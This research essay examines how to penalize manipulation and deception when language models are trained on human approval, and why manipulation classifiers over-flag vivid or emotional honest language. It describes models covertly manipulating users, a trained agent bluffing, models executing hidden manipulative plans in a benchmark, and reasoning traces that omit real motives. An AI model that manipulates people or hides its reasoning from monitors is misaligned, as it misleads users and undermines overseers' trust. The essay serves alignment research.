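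In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also had a debriefing conversation, and the effect of those arguments lasted. Debriefing therefore reversed the influence of mostly false arguments but preserved that of mostly true ones, as a good substitute should. However, these were well-known theories, and the model doing the debriefing could recognize the false claims. A debriefer that shared the overseer's mistake about the screening test would wrongly move a patient's estimate from 2% back up to 95%. Debriefing also requires a second conversation for every score, and the debriefer can manipulate people too.

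### Penalizing changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a baseline that doesn't depend on what anyone would endorse. A recommender system chooses the items in a person's feed, usually to maximize engagement. If developers train it to maximize engagement over a long period, it can learn to change users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. The paper's method for discouraging this has three steps.

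First, developers estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They train a model on records of what past systems showed each user and what the user chose. The model infers each user's preferences and how they develop, so developers can use it to simulate the new recommender's effect before releasing it.

Next, they pick a baseline of "safe shifts", meaning changes they are willing to trust. They use both the user's initial preferences and how those preferences would have developed if the system had shown items at random. They call the second baseline the natural shift and treat it as a rough approximation to having no recommender.

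The last step changes the training objective to the sum of three scores, which rate the chosen items by the user's current, initial and natural preferences respectively. A system that reshapes a user's tastes can do well on the first score but will tend to do badly on the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Value of the chosen items, according to | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
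|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system pushed users' preferences towards one part of the possible range, then served them content they would not have valued before. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. These systems were trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained a system on the learned model, as a real company would have to, the penalty worked almost as well.

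The results show that the method can work under favourable conditions. The researchers designed the simulation so that a system could gain by manipulating preferences, and they measured success with the same three quantities that the penalized system was trained to maximize. They acknowledge that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways, and that their baselines will flag some harmless changes. For example, a system that gradually introduced someone to jazz might lose reward even if the person was delighted with the result.

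This kind of baseline can't be applied directly to arguments. The equivalent of initial preferences would be the listener's initial belief, so the penalty would once more measure raw belief change. The vivid, true statement about the screening test would again get a penalty of 90 points.

### Beliefs with known answers

Later work turned to beliefs about matters with known answers. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used an after-minus-before score like the one above, but replaced the endorsed belief with the true facts. Abdulhai, Carroll, Dragan and others had earlier developed a measure that added up the size of each change in belief. The 2025 paper rejects that measure as a guide to deception because it doesn't distinguish changes towards the truth from changes away from it.

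In one of the four simulated tasks, a language model tried to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to visit a house. The researchers had a list of the house's true features. A separate model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature before and after the conversation, and the researchers added up how far each belief had moved toward or away from the facts.

They also asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were, across all four tasks. The new score correlated at 0.79 with these ratings, compared with 0.74 for raw belief change and between 0.58 and 0.67 for three measures that judged the speaker's statements one at a time. The gap between 0.79 and 0.74 may be small because of the choice of tasks. The two scores differ most when a speaker corrects a false belief that the listener holds firmly, which someone selling a house seldom needs to do.

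The researchers then used the score as a penalty when training a small model on the house task. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. But it did worse at the task, with an average reward of 0.40 compared with 0.53.

So penalties based on the listener's beliefs can reduce deception when somebody has a list of the facts. Abdulhai and colleagues also relied on a simulated listener with no reason to suspect the seller. Real house buyers expect some exaggeration, so a message that misleads a trusting model might not mislead them.

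### A legal test based on effects

The EU AI Act judges manipulation partly by its effects. Article 5 (*Prohibited AI Practices*) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they meet two conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

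A 2026 amendment did not change these two clauses, but it added bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, released in February 2025, treat the technique, the distortion and the harm as separate components. According to the law firm Freshfields, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that a system is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions. About a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

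The test is much narrower than a training penalty would need to be. A chatbot's false 95% may well cause significant harm if it sends a healthy patient for a risky biopsy, but probably doesn't if the patient only loses a night's sleep. Developers would want to discourage the reply in both cases. A regulator can also investigate one system in depth, with documents and expert witnesses, while a training penalty has to be calculated automatically for each reply.

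The law doesn't rely on effects alone, either. An honest doctor who tells a patient about a serious risk may also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, but the warning improves their ability to make an informed one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that lawmakers extended the ban to distortions that nobody intended. But unless the technique is subliminal, it must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive for the ban to apply.

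## Can it be judged by the speaker's reasons?

Two speakers, like Gorin's insincere candidate and a devout one, can use the same words with the same effect, and perhaps only one of them is manipulating. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Michael Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me", which could be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder.

Two models could likewise both write the vivid true reply about the screening test. One uses the picture of the waiting room because it helps patients see why the answer is 2%. The other uses it because overseers like vivid replies, and would have used it just as readily to support an answer of 95%. Both serve this patient equally well, but the second may mislead the next one. A model's reasons matter in practice because they help predict what it will do when a manipulative reply would earn more approval.

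### Indifference

In Klenk's own account, manipulators are indifferent, in that they choose a method of influence because it works, not because they aim to reveal reasons to the target. Revealing reasons means helping people respond to whatever supports a belief or action, and an emotional picture can do that as well as an argument.

The account faults manipulators for what Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls negligence. It competes with Noggle's trickery account, on which the manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty state of mind. Klenk argues that many manipulators have no such aim. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level wants children to eat it, and doesn't care whether they reason badly in choosing it. In another of Klenk's examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The voters'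 beliefs aren't faulty. A defender of the trickery account could reply that the politician made them break a rule against acting on insincere influence, but Klenk thinks this is close to circular, because it defines manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated.

A third case is closer to AI training. A website owner lets software try several designs and keep whichever sells most. The winning design makes cancelling a subscription exhausting. The owner never meant to trick anyone and may not have looked at the design.

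Klenk tests for indifference by asking whether the influencer would still have used the chosen method if it had not revealed reasons. Someone who would have is manipulating. The politician presumably fails this test, since he would have switched to bad arguments if they had polled better. A marketer who puts up a poster of a medicine's real benefits can pass it without caring much about the poster's readers, so the test concerns the choice of method and not whether the speaker is unselfish.

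This seems harsh on the politician, who gave the voters only good arguments. It also creates a problem for a penalty, which applies to a message. If developers subtract reward from a sound argument because the model chose it for a bad reason, training makes sound arguments rarer and may not improve the model's reasons.

### Indifference in a trained model

A language model could count as indifferent because of how training shaped it, regardless of what goes on inside it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) uses YouTube's recommender system as an example. The system's influence on viewers is not accidental, because it optimizes for engagement, even if nobody intended any particular effect.

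Read this way, the account covers too much. The reward in approval training has no term for whether a reply reveals reasons, so every reply from a model trained only on approval would be manipulative, including the plain, correct answer of 2%. Klenk acknowledges the risk that generative AI will count as necessarily manipulative. M would then equal 1 for every message, so the penalty would subtract the same amount from every reward and wouldn't change which replies training favours.

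Developers would therefore need a score that differs between replies. Klenk suggests comparing what a system actually wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. One could try this with two copies of a model, one trained on approval and the other trained to explain. For any feature of a reply,

score = ln(how often the approval copy uses it / how often the explaining copy uses it)

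If, hypothetically, the approval copy invented a deadline in 20% of replies and the explaining copy did so in 1%, the score would be ln 20, or about 3.0. If both used the waiting-room picture equally often, it would score 0, as it should. But harmless habits can also score badly. Baldo and colleagues' model began about 60% of its counselling replies with "Okay". If an explaining copy did so in 2%, the habit would score ln 30, or about 3.4, which is worse than the invented deadline.

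The comparison also needs a model trained to reveal reasons. That training requires a reward for revealing reasons, and anyone who had that reward could use it directly.

### Do AI systems have intentions?

On the trickery account, manipulation requires an intention to trick, so a system without intentions could mislead millions of people without manipulating them. Klenk notes that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, although recent models have revived the debate.

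In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Jessica Pepp and colleagues discuss a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* concludes from this that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, so the engineers' intentions matter less than whether the company took enough precautions before releasing it.

Others keep intention but define it by behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll and three colleagues, says a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness or moral status. The paper also describes co-author Hal Ashton's test, which is based on criminal law. Under that test, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits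 from it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue that courts can treat AI conduct as intentional for specific purposes without granting AI systems personhood.

The disagreement matters less for a training penalty than it seems to, because both sides are interested in what a system's behaviour is organized to achieve. Developers can investigate that by changing which methods earn approval and seeing whether the model changes its methods too, without having to decide whether to call the result an intention.

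### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and his three colleagues arrive at their definition of manipulation by considering four things.

- **Incentive:** does influencing the person increase the system's reward in training?
- **Intent:** does the system act as though it were planning that influence?
- **Covertness:** how far is the person unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them?
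- **Harm:** would the person have been better off without the influence?

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" defines a system as manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. The incentive doesn't have to be real, because a model with random, untrained parameters has no training objective but could still, by an unlikely chance, covertly steer everyone it talks to. The definition also leaves out harm, because some manipulation seems to do people good and because deciding which changes in belief are harmful is politically contentious.

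A language model trained on approval counts as manipulative if it covertly influences people to give more approval across a wide range of situations. A system that does this to one person in one setting, and otherwise behaves randomly, probably doesn't count. A system also counts if it tries to exploit a weakness that people turn out not to have, which the paper calls attempted manipulation. Scores based on the listener's beliefs would miss that case.

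The definition has two gaps, both acknowledged in the paper. The first is that any behaviour fits some objective. For a behaviour x, one can invent an objective f with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 for every other behaviour y, and the system will look as if it were pursuing f. The suggested repair is to consider only objectives simpler than the behaviour they explain. "Gets more approval" passes this test because it is a short description of thousands of conversations, while an objective that singles out one conversation fails because it is about as long as the conversation.

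The other gap is that a system may not use the same concepts as people. It might influence some part of a person's mental state that psychology has no name for, and its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone.

Measurement is also difficult, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes, and there is no agreed way to establish that a system is planning. The definition is more useful for judging a model's general tendencies than for scoring individual replies, since a single reply can't show a pattern across situations.

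### Cutting the link through belief

Another approach avoids having to detect bad reasons, by changing the training objective so that the model has no incentive to influence the overseer's belief. It starts with a causal influence diagram, a drawing with arrows between the model's decision, other relevant quantities and the reward. For approval training, the important part is

message → overseer's belief → approval

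There is also an arrow straight from the message to approval, because overseers reward things like clear writing whatever they believe about the subject. The model has an incentive to control the overseer's belief because a path runs from the message, through that belief, to the reward. The model may not act on this incentive, but training will tend to find replies that raise the reward by changing the belief.

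Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to remove such an incentive even when the environment contains it. They call the thing the agent should leave alone the "delicate state". Applied to approval, with the overseer's belief as the delicate state, the method would go as follows:

1. Choose a baseline message, such as "I don't know".
2. Estimate what the overseer would believe after reading the baseline.
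3. For each candidate reply, calculate the approval it would get from an overseer who still held that belief.
4. Use this figure as the reward.

In symbols, training normally maximizes

approval(message, belief after the message)

while the path-specific version maximizes

approval(message, belief after the baseline)

The reply can still earn reward through the direct arrow, but it earns none by changing the overseer's mind. Farquhar and colleagues say the result can be interpreted as an agent that doesn't intend to use the delicate state. Penalizing belief change would give the model an incentive to keep people's beliefs fixed, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no incentive either way. The model may still change beliefs by accident, and a reply chosen for its clear writing can mislead people.

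### The honest advocate

Someone who explains the screening test honestly also intends to change the overseer's belief. To see what happens to that person, suppose approval is half writing quality and half agreement. Agreement is 1 minus the gap between the figure in the reply and the figure the overseer believes. The overseer initially believes the figure is 95% and would still believe that after the baseline message. The two true replies score 0.9 for writing quality, and the false one scores 0.7.

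| Reply | Belief after reading it | Ordinary approval | Approval with belief held at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the answer is 2% | 5% | 0.935 | 0.485 |
| States 2% without explaining | 95% | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Agrees that it is 95% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In ordinary training, the explanation gets the most reward because it works. When the belief is held fixed, the explanation gets no more reward than a bare assertion, and the false reply gets more than either.

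The method removes the incentive for manipulation, but it also removes the incentive for explanation. For example, if a well-written false argument (quality 0.9) moves an undecided overseer from 50% to 95%, holding the belief at 50% lowers the argument's approval from 0.95 to 0.725, a loss of 0.225. A true explanation of the same quality that moves this overseer from 50% to 5% loses the same amount, falling from 0.935 to 0.71. This happens because both earn their reward by changing the overseer's belief, which the method holds fixed.

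One could fix the belief at a better value, such as what the overseer would think after reading a reliable independent explanation. With the belief fixed at 2%, the true explanation scores 0.95 and the false reply 0.385. But this value is Tarsney's endorsed belief again, and finding it requires knowing the answer. Another option is to split the arrow in two, one for belief change through reasons and one for belief change by other means, and cut only the second. Somebody would then have to tell the two apart, which is what M was meant to do.

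*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises the same difficulty about which belief changes to allow. Its example is a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, whose whole purpose is to change what students believe and which would be useless without an incentive to do so. Path-specific objectives look more promising for mental states that a system has little need to change when helping honestly, such as a user's attachment to a chatbot.

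### Deception in causal games

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) offers a definition of deception that treats honest advocates more fairly. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false statement that the first agent doesn't believe. The paper states this definition in causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker.

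Belief and intention are again defined by behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true. It intends an effect if the effect is part of why it chose the action, which means it might have acted differently if the effect had been going to happen anyway.

One of their examples is a small war game. A defender is either strong or weak, and the attacker can't see which. The attacker sees whether the defender holds its ground or retreats, then decides whether to attack. A weak defender would rather retreat, but cares even more about not being attacked. When the researchers trained a defender only to do well, it learned to hold its ground even when weak, so that the attacker would treat it as strong. This meets the definition, because a weak defender would have retreated if it were safe from attack either way. When the researchers used a path-specific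 objective that ignored the effect on the attacker's decision, the defender learned to retreat when weak. They also reduced deception in language models whose goal was to be rated as truthful.

The honest advocate passes this test, because the belief they cause is true and they hold it themselves. A model that made the physicians' mistake in good faith also passes, if we can show that it acts as though 95% were correct. The definition isn't meant to cover nagging or guilt trips that involve no false belief, so it could supply only part of M.

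The success in the war game also doesn't carry over to teaching. The weak defender influenced the attacker only by bluffing, so removing that influence removed nothing an honest defender would have wanted. In the screening test, removing the influence also removes the explanation.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show directly why they chose a reply. *CogManip* uses this reasoning to score manipulation. Its 1,000 scenarios are split equally among emotional support, decisions near the edge of the rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. Thirteen models each played an assistant in every scenario, talking for four turns with a user played by GPT-4o. In each turn, the assistant wrote a "thought" hidden from the user and then a reply. A GPT-4o judge read both and scored the conversation from 0 to 10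 on each of the fifteen strategies, for a maximum of 150.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, significantly more than the other nine. These four are among the more capable models in the set, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower. The most common strategies were excessive flattery or empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. Two blunter strategies, denying facts the user had stated and refusing to give up a refuted claim, never appeared in 13,000 conversations.

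The scores are weaker evidence of the models' own tendencies than they seem. The instructions gave each assistant a "hidden KPI" (a target to pursue) and a description of the user's vulnerabilities. They told it never to mention the target and to use the "thought" to plan how to reach it. An assistant that follows these instructions conceals a private aim from the user, which is most of what it takes to be scored as pretending to share the user's goals or to be neutral.

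The judge also had strict instructions. It was not to give a zero lightly, and it could count one extra empathetic sentence as manipulation if the assistant had planned it. Under these instructions, a doctor who thinks "she's frightened, so I'll begin with the good news" and then does so could score a point or more, because the doctor planned to influence the patient and carried out the plan.

To check the judge, fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. Adjusted for how harshly each person scored, the correlation between the judge's scores and the people's was 0.459. The paper calls this strong evidence of consistency, but the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation (0.459²). The paper also reports a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the simulated user's resistance. The same judge produced both scores from the same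 conversation, so this correlation is weak evidence that the strategies would work on people.

Comparing the thought with the reply also assumes that the thought gives the reasons that actually produced the reply, which may not be true. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). This pushed models towards answering (A), but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The thoughts in CogManip are also harder to interpret because the assistant had to write them in a set role. A thought that contains a manipulative plan is still useful evidence, particularly if the reply then carries out the plan. A thought with no sign of manipulation is much weaker evidence of honesty, and would be weaker still if training penalized models for what they wrote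 in their thoughts.

### Message, effect and reasons

A model's reasons are more useful for testing it than for penalizing its individual replies. A tester can vary what earns approval across many conversations and look for a pattern in the replies, but a penalty applies to a single reply, which may be a good one that the model chose for a bad reason. Scores based on the message or its effect fail in different cases.

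| What the penalty judges | What it needs | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message | The text, and the facts behind its claims | The insincere candidate; true statements selected to mislead | Real deadlines and justified fear, if it can't check them |
| The effect on the listener | Beliefs before and after, and the belief the listener would endorse | Attempts that fail; invented evidence for a true conclusion, unless someone asks about the evidence | Surprising truths, if the reference answer is wrong; as manipulation, honest mistakes |
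| The speaker's reasons | What the model would have done if another method had paid better, or a trustworthy record of its reasoning | Motives that the record leaves out; sincere speakers who stir up unwarranted fear | Sound arguments chosen because they win approval; planned tact |

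## Why do manipulation classifiers flag vivid, emotional and confident language?

Most penalties will probably have to be based on the message alone. Manipulators often write vividly, emotionally or confidently, and these styles are much easier to detect than an attempt to exploit someone. A classifier can therefore do well in testing by detecting only these styles.

### An example with invented figures

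Suppose 80% of the manipulative messages in a training set are vivid, compared with 20% of the honest ones. A simple classifier could exploit this by flagging every vivid message and passing every plain one. It would catch 80% of the manipulative messages with a 20% false positive rate, making it 80% accurate. It measures only vividness, yet its results look decent for a first attempt.

Now suppose 60% of honest arguments for surprising truths are vivid. The classifier would wrongly flag 60% of these arguments, three times its rate for honest messages overall. This would be hard to detect from the overall rate. If such arguments make up 5% of honest messages, the classifier flags about 18% of the other 95%, so including the surprising truths raises the overall rate by only about two percentage points.

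Vividness is also weaker evidence of manipulation in these arguments. With equal numbers of manipulative and honest messages, 80% of the vivid messages in the training set are manipulative. Among arguments for surprising conclusions, if 80% of the manipulative ones are still vivid, along with 60% of the honest ones, that share drops to 80 / (80 + 60), or 57%, little better than chance.

Honest writers have a reason to be more vivid when the truth is surprising, because their readers strongly expect something else. To reach 95% confidence in a claim, a reader who starts at 50% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 5% needs evidence that is 361 times as likely. Vivid wording adds no evidence, but it can get people to take in evidence they would otherwise dismiss. Someone who is sure that a positive test means a 95% chance of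 illness may read "about 2%" as a misprint. A description of a waiting room where fifty healthy people and one sick person have all tested positive is harder to dismiss.

Training on approval could strengthen the pattern. If plain statements of surprising truths fail to convince overseers, training will tend to reinforce vivid ones instead. The 60% is only a guess, though, and developers would have to measure the rate in their own data.

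A real classifier can pick up this confound from the definition its developers write, the honest examples they collect, or the raters who label the messages.

### Definitions that include the style

In *ExTax*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a disinformation detector that rates each text on seventeen features, including fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness. They define emotion as language "designed to bypass purely rational processing" by triggering feelings. In their instructions to the models that label the texts, they call all five emotions types of "emotional manipulation".

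Under these definitions, an honest message can count as manipulation because of its subject. Fear covers language that makes readers feel threatened, often by stressing immediate risks or serious health concerns, whether or not the risks are real. Sadness covers language about the suffering of helpless victims, so Noggle's honest famine appeal would count as manipulation.

Luo and colleagues had four language models label each text, and moved a label towards 0.5 when the models disagreed. This reduces the influence of one model's mistakes, but they acknowledge that it can't correct biases that all the models share. If all four follow the same flawed definition and find sadness in the famine appeal, the label stays at 1.

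ExTax uses emotions only as inputs, and a separate label records whether a text is disinformation. The emotions do seem to carry some information, since fake news in the researchers' data was more strongly associated with anger and fear. In one run, the complete system caught 81% of the fake items, compared with 60% for a basic version, but it also wrongly flagged 12% of the real news, up from 7%. Luo and colleagues recommend using the system to support human decisions, not as an automated moderator. A developer who used the emotion labels as M would penalize emotion directly, whether or not the message was honest.

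Research on fallacies has a similar problem, because several datasets list emotional appeal as a type of fallacy. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, pointing out that emotions can be justified, as fear is when the house is burning.

### Honest examples that are too easy

Even with a good definition, a classifier's data may include no honest messages that resemble manipulation. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a detector for persuasive text that people plant online to make AI search tools rank something higher. The detector caught 89.6% of one kind of attack and 96.2% of another, while flagging only 1.2% of honest texts.

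According to the paper, the error rate is low because honest texts in the data rarely used any persuasive device forcefully. The scoring rule lifts a text above the threshold if it uses even one device forcefully enough, so an honest text that did so would be flagged too. The 1.2% mostly reflects how few of the honest texts did. The judge in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* had a similar advantage on its clear examples, where it was far more accurate than on borderline ones.

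### A test on fallacies

The closest direct evidence about easy examples concerns fallacies, not manipulation. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) tested whether fallacy detectors recognize bad reasoning or only the kinds of argument in which it tends to occur.

They used the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, such as citing an expert. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing an argument, such as whether the person cited is an expert on the subject. An argument about the climate can pass if it cites a climatologist, but citing a talk-show host instead is the fallacy called appeal to authority. A good detector would flag only the argument that cites the talk-show host, although both have the same form.

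A dataset can test this ability only if it includes valid arguments that use the same schemes as its fallacies. Two annotators found three such arguments among 183 items labeled "valid" or "none" in four standard datasets. The rest included off-topic remarks, bare opinions, fragments, and arguments of unrelated kinds. On data like this, a detector that flagged every appeal to an expert would wrongly flag almost no valid items.

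Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing valid arguments, one for each fallacious comment, on the same topic, with the same scheme and a similar length and tone. A second model, from a different developer, screened out arguments that used a different scheme or reached the opposite conclusion. This left 655 matched arguments for the main dataset, CoCoLoFa, a set of comments on news articles.

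A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's valid items, but it flagged 58.9% of the matched arguments. For a classifier trained on Reddit comments, the corresponding rates were 5.7% and 62.0%.

The new arguments could have been harder to classify for an unrelated reason, such as being machine-written. As a control, the same language model wrote a valid argument on each topic using a different scheme. If machine-written text were the problem, the classifier should have given both sets the original comment's fallacy label about equally often, but it gave that label to the matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often. It labelled 85.9% of the controls with the fallacy that goes with their own scheme, and only 0.4% with the original comment's fallacy. The classifier had learned to recognize the type of argument but not to tell good examples from bad ones. For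 example, if the original was a bad appeal to authority and the control was a sound argument about where a policy might lead, it would usually label the control "slippery slope".

Three people who couldn't see the classifier's answers also checked whether 72 of the matched arguments were valid, and confirmed 67. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa (56.6%), so hidden fallacies explain very little of the increase. The researchers then found 13 matched valid arguments written by ordinary people, and the classifier flagged seven. It flagged only 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used none of the schemes. The sample of 13 is small, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to machine-written text.

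A detector's failure rate in use could differ from 58.9%, because another language model might have written easier or harder arguments. The wording of the question also strongly affects the results. Singh and colleagues gave the same items to three general-purpose language models that they had not trained on the datasets. When the models had to choose a fallacy type or "none", Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of the original valid items and 37.6% of the matched ones, while Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no difference. When asked only whether an argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than the original items, by 8 to 33 percentage points. Asking a judge model to find cues on a list seems closer to asking it to choose a fallacy type, which caused more trouble.

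A manipulation dataset could easily have the same gap, although the study didn't vary vividness and a type of argument is different from a style of writing. The matched honest examples it might lack include frightening warnings about real dangers, urgent messages about real deadlines, and appeals to guilt from people who have been wronged. If only three of the 183 honest messages in a test set were of these kinds, we could learn almost nothing from the overall false positive rate about how the classifier treats them.

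Developers can deliberately collect harder examples. Touché 2026, a competition in fallacy detection, included valid arguments chosen because they resembled particular fallacies. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of these, compared with 16.3% of ordinary valid Reddit items and 42.9% of the matched arguments written for Reddit. Choosing lookalikes evidently made the test harder, though less so than writing a valid counterpart to each fallacy.

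### Tests closer to manipulation

Comparable tests of manipulation classifiers are scarce. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a small one in an appendix. A language model argued either for the correct answer to a technical question or for the wrong answer at one of three levels of aggressiveness. The same model then rated how manipulative each response was, from 0 to 100, without being told which side it was reading.

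| What the judge had besides the response | Honest arguer | Subtle | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct and incorrect answers | 5 | 48 | 59 | 64 |
| The source documents | 29 | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Nothing | 41 | 24 | 26 | 31 |

When the judge saw only the text (bottom row), it rated the honest arguer the most manipulative. Levy and colleagues suggest that the task is very hard without documents to check the claims against. That would explain four similar scores, but not why the honest arguer scored highest. The test used one question and 20 responses per arguer, so the result may not generalize. Still, a training penalty that scored only the text would rely on a judge with the same limited information.

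The closest evidence on how style affects classifiers comes from fake news detection. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) used language models to rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone while keeping the facts. The detectors tended to label neutral articles real and often labeled emotional ones fake. They could therefore reject a true story because its tone was emotional, or accept a false one because its tone was neutral. Developers could test a manipulation classifier by rewriting text in the same way.

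### Raters who reject the conclusion

Labels can also go wrong because raters dislike where an argument leads. To study this, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, described five nudge techniques to 462 American adults. Each description came with an example of either a liberal or a conservative use, chosen at random. One technique, telling people how others behave in the same situation, might encourage poor people to claim food assistance or rich people to claim tax breaks.

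The researchers told participants to ignore the example and rate the technique in general, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The example still affected the ratings. Very liberal participants rated a technique about 0.62 standard deviations more favourably when the example was liberal, while very conservative participants rated it 0.26 standard deviations more favourably when the example was conservative.

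A second experiment kept the policy the same and changed only its sponsor. Participants read about automatic enrolment in pensions under either the Bush or the Obama administration, and the estimated biases at the two political extremes were 0.51 and 0.60. Experience in government didn't seem to reduce the bias. Among 107 senior state and local officials, the corresponding figures were 0.73 and 0.85, and a sample of 48 mayors showed a similar pattern, though with weaker statistical support. When the researchers left out the examples and sponsors in the first two experiments, the link between participants' politics and their ratings disappeared.

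The same thing could easily happen when people label arguments, although "manipulative" was only one of six ratings that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, and opposing a policy is different from disbelieving a claim. Suppose a rater is sure that the answer to the screening test is 95%, and a reply describes frightened patients and concludes 2%. The rater might naturally call the description a trick to explain why such a convincing reply seems wrong to them. A few hundred labels like that would teach a classifier to associate vividness with manipulation, particularly in arguments for surprising truths.

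Hiding the conclusion from raters would remove this bias, but it would also remove information they need. For example, they can't judge whether a frightening picture is fair without knowing what it is supposed to show.

Using language models as raters doesn't solve the problem. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. An argument can be valid in this sense and have an absurd conclusion. For example, if all dogs are reptiles and all reptiles lay eggs, then all dogs lay eggs. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, depended heavily on whether the conclusion was believable.

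| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The researchers summarize this as a content effect, the average advantage when believability points to the right answer:

½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 35 percentage points

The unbelievable conclusions in this test were false, but a judge that lacks the relevant facts can't distinguish them from conclusions that are surprising and true. If it wrongly classifies a persuasive argument as invalid, it may well attribute the argument's persuasiveness to illegitimate means.

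Asking the model to reason step by step before answering cut the content effect to about 10 points. For the newer Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to about 1. *DERELAB* (2026) reports near-universal confirmation bias when language models revise their beliefs, and finds that an extended thinking mode suppresses it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that a judge model's prior beliefs play a significant role in subjective debates. Letting the judge reason first is therefore an obvious precaution, but it takes time and costs money on every output, so developers may be tempted to leave it out.

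### When emotion hides bad reasoning

Style may deserve some attention because emotional wording can make bad arguments harder to recognize. Chen and colleagues used language models to write four emotional versions of each of 200 fallacious arguments, by adding a personal story or a mental picture, or swapping in loaded words. Three people then read each argument and named the fallacy, or said there was none.

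The share of arguments they recognized as fallacious fell from about 91% to about 86%. They also became worse at naming the right fallacy. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.563 on the originals to about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. Loaded words usually reduced performance the most, perhaps because they are spread through the argument, while a story leaves the original sentences intact.

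The effect depended on the emotion readers reported feeling:

| Strongest emotion reported | Score for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

The researchers didn't assign these feelings at random, so some arguments may have been both sadder and harder. The difference between enjoyment and no emotion could also be due to chance. Even so, the table gives little support to a penalty that treats all emotional language alike.

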